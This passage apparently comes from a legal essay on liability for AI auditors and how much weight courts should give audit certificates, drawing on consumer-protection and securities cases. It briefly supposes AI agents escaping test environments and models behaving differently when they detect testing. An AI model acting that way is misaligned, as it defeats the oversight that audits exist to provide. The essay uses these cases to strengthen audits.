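Negligence is the best liability standard to start with for AI audits. Fox (2009), in *Civil Liability and Mandatory Disclosure*, proposes a similar rule for companies' annual filings, under which an outside certifier would face limited liability if a filing was materially false and the certifier had not investigated properly. Strict liability is premature because nobody knows how often a careful AI auditor will approve inadequate procedures, so auditors could not price the risk. Damages for ordinary negligence should be capped at an amount auditors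 can insure, with no cap for gross negligence or recklessness. An offence modelled on section 507 would add a penalty for auditors who sign opinions they know they have no good reason to believe.

A cap on damages that is low enough to insure will often be too low to deter leniency by itself, but legislators can also raise the chance of exposure or reduce the gain from leniency. If repeat inspections like those in Gujarat raised the chance of exposure from 5% to 20%, damages of €30 million would be enough in the example. If someone other than the developer chose the auditor, and this cut the gain from leniency from €10 million to €1 million, the expected loss of reputation would offset that gain without any damages. Legislators who do not want to expose AI auditors to enormous claims therefore have another reason to take the choice of auditor away from developers.

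### Proposals for AI auditors

Writers on AI auditing have so far focused more on protecting auditors than on making them liable. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls for legal safeguards for auditors and the developers of audit tools, and for ways to hold people accountable when harm occurs. It also warns that auditors who consult for a client they audit have a serious conflict of interest.

The plan for AI Assurance Levels recommends a "safe harbor", a rule protecting evaluators who act in good faith and follow established practice. It recommends keeping the protection narrow, so that the developer, the auditor or both are always liable for harm within the audit's scope. It also proposes an oversight body modelled on the PCAOB, which could inspect AI auditors, fine them and withdraw their accreditation.

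A safe harbour makes good sense for testing. Evaluators try to make models misbehave, which may break the developer's terms of service, and the developer could suspend their accounts or threaten to sue. The plan would protect evaluators who followed disclosed rules, reported problems responsibly and did not misuse sensitive information. Without waiting for a statute, developers can publish permission to test their models and promise not to retaliate.

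Auditors also need protection when they publish criticism. A developer whose share price fell after a bad report might sue the auditor, and even a weak case could ruin a small non-profit. Without protection, an auditor might approve a doubtful system to avoid being sued.

The same protection should not cover careless clean opinions. If developers could sue them over criticism but victims could never sue them over approval, auditors would have a financial reason to approve, as Germany's Federal Court of Justice observed about notified bodies in the PIP litigation.

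A liability rule also has to specify who is liable, which is less obvious when software does much of the audit. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* would require the opinion to be signed by a named person who has the authority to withhold it, and would not allow an AI system to issue one. A signature is only useful if the signer has had time to check the work, and the three people who investigated OpenAI's agents could not read all the records themselves.

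Legislators could make auditors liable only for opinions they have agreed to let the developer use in its defence, much as section 11 requires an expert's consent. An organisation such as METR could then publish its findings without becoming liable whenever a developer quoted them. An auditor who consented could charge for the risk, and a developer that could not find a consenting auditor would have to prove its defence with other evidence.

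## How much weight a court should give a certificate

When a developer relies on a clean audit, the court has to decide how much the audit adds to the other evidence. Courts have dealt with similar questions for decades, because shops and importers cite other people's tests in their defence, and banks cite other people's audits.

### Crayons, tricycles and a vet

Several English consumer protection laws excuse a business that proves it "took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence" to avoid the offence. Slabe's proposed defence for AI developers uses almost the same words, so court decisions under those laws are a good guide to how an English court might treat a developer's certificate.

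A certificate is usually better evidence of a business's precautions than of its diligence. The High Court treated these as separate requirements in *London Borough of Croydon v Pinch A Pound (UK) Ltd* (2010), where a corner shop had sold a utility knife to two 15-year-olds working with trading standards officers. It held that a business must set up reasonable precautions, then make sure that its staff follow them and that the precautions remain adequate.

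The judges added that neither the illegal sale nor the precaution the shop added afterwards ruled out the defence by itself. (The prosecutors in the Skansen case viewed Skansen's new policy less favourably.) The shop still lost because its signs, training and record of refused sales had serious shortcomings.

Oxfordshire County Council's *Examples of previous court cases* summarises several cases in which a business relied on outside checks. In *Rotherham MBC v Raysun* (1988), a large importer brought in crayons labelled "poisonless" that broke the safety rules. It had told the Hong Kong manufacturer about the British requirements and asked to hear only about adverse test reports, but received none. It also had one packet analysed from a yearly batch of 7,000 to 10,000 dozen. The defence failed because one packet was too small a sample, and because the lack of adverse reports did not show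 that anyone had tested the crayons.

Another importer, P&M Supplies, sent a director to inspect a toy factory in China and tested 18 toys from a batch of 80,000. Some of the toys had eyes that came off. In 1991 the court held that the company had to prove its sampling was statistically adequate and had failed to do so. If one toy in 20 had been faulty, a random test of 18 would have had about a 40% chance of finding no faulty toys. AI auditors have the same problem with rare behaviour. If a model tries to escape in one run out of 1,000, an auditor who watches 300 runs has a 74% chance of seeing no attempt.

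The closest case to that of a developer relying on an ISO certificate is *Balding v Lew-Ways* (1995). A toy tricycle had a dangerous protrusion, and the company produced a test report showing that the tricycle met the relevant British and European standard. The court rejected the defence because complying with a published standard does not guarantee compliance with the law. The company had never asked whether the tricycle met the essential safety requirements in the regulations.

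A dog dealer made a similar mistake in 1971, after selling a cross-breed as a Sheltie. The dealer pointed out that a vet had examined the dog and raised no objection, but nobody had asked the vet what breed it was. In 1977 a toy wholesaler argued that it had given trading standards officers an open invitation to take samples. The court held that the wholesaler could not delegate its responsibility to the officers. A court would probably reject the same argument from a developer that had let AISI test its models.

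Businesses have done better in court when they made an outside standard part of a system they ran themselves. One used-car dealer was acquitted even though a salesman had misdescribed a car's mileage. The dealer had adopted a code of practice drawn up in consultation with the Office of Fair Trading, trained its salesmen in the code and held regular meetings to reinforce it.

The council's summaries are brief, and it warns readers not to rely on any single case. Testing paint for lead is also far cheaper and more conclusive than testing an AI model, so a court might be more willing to let a developer rely on a specialist. On the other hand, courts expect more of large companies. When Boots sold pencils containing too much heavy metal, the court thought the company should have tested random samples, even though they might not have revealed the problem. A village shop might not have had to run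 such tests.

A statutory provision quoted in *Kenworthy v The Council for the Borough of North Tyneside*, a toy safety case, gives courts a useful test for defendants who relied on information from someone else. The court considers what the defendant did to verify the information, what else the defendant could reasonably have done, and whether the defendant had any reason to disbelieve it. Vale would have had trouble showing that it had no such reason, since Potamos had already calculated a worrying safety factor for its dam.

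Judges have given official approval more weight in civil claims over defective products. In a claim about an artificial hip, the court accepted that regulatory approval and compliance with standards may be "powerful evidence" of how safe people are entitled to expect a product to be (Crown Office Chambers, *Wilkes v DePuy International Limited*, 2016). Compliance is still not a complete defence, according to the law firm RPC's *Life sciences December 2016* (2016).

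Two differences weaken the hip case as support for AI certificates. The patient had to prove that the product was defective, whereas a developer using a procedures defence has to prove that its procedures were adequate. The hip's manufacturer also had to meet detailed requirements for medical devices, and AI auditors have few comparable standards to apply.

### Relying on an expert in American securities law

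American law gives more protection to people who rely on an auditor, but only if they are outsiders. Section 11 of the Securities Act, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, makes directors and underwriters (the banks that sell newly issued securities to the public) potentially liable for false statements in a registration statement. For most of the document, they have a defence only if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe it was true. For the parts that rest on an expert's authority, such as audited accounts, they do not have to investigate and must prove only that they did not believe those parts were false and had no reasonable ground to.

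The issuer, the company whose securities are on sale, cannot avoid liability by proving that it relied on an expert or took any other kind of care, so Congress was not singling out reliance on experts. Still, a bank may trust the auditor because the bank did not keep the company's books. An AI developer is more like the issuer, since it runs the procedures that the auditor examined. A hospital that bought an audited AI system would be more like the bank.

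Even outsiders cannot rely on an auditor once they have seen signs ("red flags") that the audited figures may be wrong. WorldCom, an American telecommunications company, sold bonds in 2000 and 2001, went bankrupt in 2002, and later corrected its accounts by about $76 billion. The bonds' underwriters argued that they were entitled to trust the clean opinions of WorldCom's auditor, Arthur Andersen. Judge Cote of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York refused to accept that defence without a trial (*In re Worldcom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, 2004).

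WorldCom had reported much lower costs, relative to its revenue, than its closest competitors, AT&T and Sprint. The banks argued that this was public and that nobody had said it suggested fraud. Cote held that a jury could still find that the gap should have led a prudent person to investigate, even though Andersen had audited the figures. The chief executive's personal wealth also depended heavily on WorldCom's share price, but this was not a red flag, because the banks had no reason to think he was dishonest.

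The banks had only "comfort letters" from Andersen for WorldCom's quarterly accounts, which the firm had reviewed but not audited. Cote wrote in *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* that the letters would be important evidence but could not establish the defence by themselves. The banks had to prove that they had made a reasonable investigation, even if no investigation would have uncovered the fraud. The defendant in the Boots case likewise could not excuse a missing check by arguing that it might have found nothing.

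Cote left it to a jury to decide whether the banks had ignored red flags. The ruling also cited *Software Toolworks*, a case in which underwriters handled a red flag well. They had found a memo suggesting that the company had backdated a contract to record revenue earlier. They demanded an explanation from the auditor, insisted on written confirmation of particular contracts, and checked the accounting method with other firms. The court let them keep their defence, but said they would have lost it if they had done nothing.

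### How much a clean result proves

A clean result is strong evidence only if the auditor rarely gives one to companies that don't deserve it. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of a clean result if the procedures are adequate ÷ chance of a clean result if they are inadequate

A court can update the odds that the procedures are adequate by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the auditor would pass adequate procedures divided by the probability that it would pass inadequate ones. If an auditor passes everyone, the ratio is 1 and a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

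Under Gujarat's old system, a clean audit report was almost no evidence that a plant met the particulate limit. Duflo and colleagues found 59% of plants over the limit where auditors had reported 7%, so at least 52 of every 93 clean reports were false. A plant with a clean report therefore had at most a 44% chance of complying (41 in 93), compared with 41% for a plant picked at random. The likelihood ratio was at most about 1.1, meaning that compliant plants were at most about 1.1 times as likely as violators to get a clean report.

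The reforms made a clean result much more informative. Assuming the auditors were right whenever they reported a pollutant over the limit, clean readings across all pollutants were right about 66% of the time under the old system and 92% under the new one. The likelihood ratio rose from about 1.5 to 7. These figures are approximate, partly because a plant's pollution could change between the two measurements.

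Nobody has figures for how often AI auditors pass developers with adequate safety procedures and how often they pass those with inadequate ones. Suppose an auditor passes 95% of the first group and 20% of the second, so a developer with adequate procedures is 4.75 times as likely to pass. If there was a 50% chance before the audit that a developer's procedures were adequate, a pass raises it to 83%.

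A customer choosing between developers could reasonably rely on that figure, but a court could not, because the developer is on trial only if serious harm has happened, and harm is more likely when procedures are inadequate. If adequate procedures make the harm five times less likely, the court has to divide the odds that the procedures were adequate by five. That lowers the probability to 49%, just short of the balance of probabilities, so the developer would need other evidence to win even though its auditor was fairly good.

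This is consistent with the rule that one failure cannot prove a company's procedures inadequate. In the example, the harm alone would reduce the chance that the procedures were adequate from 50% to 17%, and the certificate brings it back to 49%. Training records, test results or evidence of an unusually determined attacker could raise it further.

The table shows how the result changes with the auditor. Every row starts from even odds, and in every row except Gujarat the auditor passes 95% of adequate developers.

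| Audit | Likelihood ratio | Chance of adequacy after a pass | Chance after a pass and the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| As lenient as Gujarat's old particulate audits | 1.1 | 53% | 18% |
| Passes 20% of inadequate developers, who can try up to three auditors | 2.0 | 67% | 29% |
| Passes 20% of inadequate developers | 4.75 | 83% | 49% |
| Passes 5% of inadequate developers | 19 | 95% | 79% |
| Two independent auditors, each passing 20% of inadequate developers, both give a pass | 22.6 | 96% | 82% |

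A second audit is valuable only if the second auditor would not make the same mistakes as the first. EY's repeated clean opinions on Wirecard, for example, should not count as several independent audits.

The 49% depends heavily on the assumptions. If adequate procedures only halve the risk of harm, it becomes 70%. The calculation also assumes that the auditor's mistakes are unrelated to how the harm happened. If the harm came through a gap that the auditor had examined and approved, a court has another reason to doubt the audit.

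A court could not estimate these numbers with any precision, and jurors should not have to try. But the court should still ask how often the auditor approves inadequate procedures, not just how reputable or experienced the auditor is.

### Comparing the failed audits

The main cases of certificates and clean audits that preceded disaster differ in what the auditor examined and how much it knew.

| Case | Did the audit cover what went wrong? | What the auditor knew | Who paid | What people at the company knew |
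|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Partly; it covered only the programme's design | Unclear | Airbus | Some members of the approval committees knew about the wrongdoing |
| Enron | Yes, the accounts | Most of the main accounting risks | Enron | Directors had heard that the accounting was "at the edge" |
| Wirecard | Yes, the cash and debts | It had warning signs but accepted documents supplied by managers | Wirecard | One of the managers on trial has largely confirmed the charges |
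| PIP | No; it covered the quality system and the design, not the finished implants | PIP hid the industrial silicone | PIP | Managers knew about the silicone |
| Brumadinho | Yes, the dam's stability | Its own low safety factor, though Vale may have withheld other information | Vale | Vale had a similar figure from Potamos and its own estimate of the risk |

The client paid the auditor in all five cases, so comparing them cannot show how much payment mattered. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence of its effect. A wider audit scope would have helped in the PIP and Airbus cases, but three of the audits covered the right thing and still failed.

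Full disclosure to the auditor is not enough either, since Andersen and TÜV SÜD knew about serious risks and gave their approval anyway. In every case, someone at the company knew something important that a reader could not have learned from the certificate. A court can require the company to disclose what it knew before the certificate counts in its favor.

### Questions for a court

These failures and the due diligence cases suggest what a court should ask about an AI audit:

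1. Did the auditor examine the procedure that failed, including any internal use of the model? If not, the certificate is like the vet's silence about the dog's breed.
2. Had the model, its tools or its safeguards changed between the audit and the harm?
3. What standard did the auditor apply, and who chose the pass mark?
4. What did the auditor test for itself, how large was the sample, and which evidence came through the company's managers?
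5. Could the model tell that it was under test, and did the auditor check whether this changed its behaviour?
6. What did the auditor ask for and not receive?
7. What did the company know that the auditor did not, and what did it do about the auditor's criticisms?
8. Who chose and paid the auditor, and which other auditors had the company consulted on the same question?
9. Has anyone repeated a sample of this auditor's work, and how often did the results agree?

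A court should ask the first two questions before the others, because the quality of the audit hardly matters if the auditor examined a different system or the developer has since replaced the safeguard that failed.

Suppose an auditor spends four months at a developer and reports in March that staff sealed every test environment in a random sample of 200. In June the developer gives its agents a new tool for installing software, and in July an agent uses it to escape its test environment. The March audit is good evidence that staff followed the rules, but almost none that the developer considered what the new tool would let an agent do. For that, the developer would need to show that it reviewed the test environments again in June.

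An auditor that passes 95% of its clients may be lenient, or may have unusually good clients. A court cannot tell which from the pass rate alone. Someone has to check the same procedures again, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat.

### The case for a presumption

A legislature could spare courts much of this work by creating a rebuttable presumption that certified procedures were adequate. Like Ball's proposed shield from tort claims, the presumption would give developers more certainty before they release a model. That certainty is valuable because a jury that has just heard about a disaster may find almost any precaution inadequate.

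But a presumption provides this certainty only if it is hard to rebut. If a few critical emails are enough to defeat it, the developer gains little protection. If instead the prosecution has to disprove adequacy beyond reasonable doubt, a developer could be acquitted even when the jury thinks its procedures were probably inadequate. Clear official guidance on particular precautions would also reduce uncertainty, without making the verdict depend on one auditor's opinion.

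A presumption would encourage developers to get audited, but like Ball's shield, it would also reward them for finding a lenient auditor, which would make certificates worse evidence. If this raised the share of inadequate developers who got a certificate from 20% to 40%, the 49% in the example would fall to 32%.

A better argument for a presumption is that judges and jurors have limited expertise. Few could tell whether a test of an AI agent was realistic, and they may be no better at choosing between two experts who disagree. A specialist auditor who spent months inside the company probably understands its procedures better than anyone who testifies for two days. Justice Powell made a similar point about accountants in a 1981 opinion quoted by Cote. He thought that relying on certified accounts was essential to financial markets, and that accountants who fail should be responsible, rather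 than the people who trusted them in good faith.

Powell was writing about underwriters, who have much less information about an issuer than a developer has about its own procedures. The court can also use the auditor's expertise without a presumption, by hearing the auditor testify and reading the working papers. Lawyers can then ask about the sample, the missing evidence and the choice of pass mark. If the parties' experts still disagree, the judge could appoint a neutral expert.

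The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of AI assessment could protect companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. If the law had also created a presumption that audited employers acted properly, its narrow scope would have given them a legal advantage.

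For now, courts should treat a certificate as one item of evidence. The burden of proof should stay with the developer, which holds most of the evidence. O'Sullivan complains that the Skansen jury received too little direction. A statute could solve this by requiring the judge to put questions like the nine above to the jury.

A limited presumption might become reasonable later, if someone other than the developer assigned the auditors and a second team regularly repeated their work. If certificates had a likelihood ratio of 7, as in the reformed Gujarat system, the chance that the developer's procedures were adequate, given the harm, would be 59% in the example, enough to meet the civil standard. But auditors may never judge an AI developer's procedures as accurately as they can measure soot, so legislators should wait for actual error rates from AI audits before creating a presumption.

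### Keeping audits candid

The more a clean certificate helps in court, the less a developer will want a critical auditor. The developer might ask the auditor to give the worst findings orally, or to leave difficult questions out of the audit. Treating the certificate as ordinary evidence reduces this incentive but does not remove it, because a prosecutor can still use a critical report.

Making all audits confidential would encourage candour, but would also let a developer commission five audits and show the court only the most favourable one. A compromise would be to let developers keep voluntary audits confidential unless they rely on one in their defence, in which case they would have to disclose every audit of the same subject from, for example, the previous three years.

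Under this rule, prosecutors would lose some valuable evidence against developers that ignored serious warnings and then chose not to rely on any audit. The confidentiality should therefore cover only the auditor's report, not the underlying test results, incident records or emails. It should not cover audits required by law, such as those in Illinois, where the Attorney General can already obtain the full report.

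Courts can also make developers less afraid of criticism by giving them credit for responding to it, as they could with Chile's periodic evaluations. A partial response is harder to judge. Suppose an auditor finds eight faults in February, and the developer fixes the six most dangerous by April and sets a deadline for the other two. If an agent causes harm in May through a fault nobody had found, the February report should help the defence. If the harm comes through one of the two remaining faults, the court will have to decide whether the delay was reasonable.
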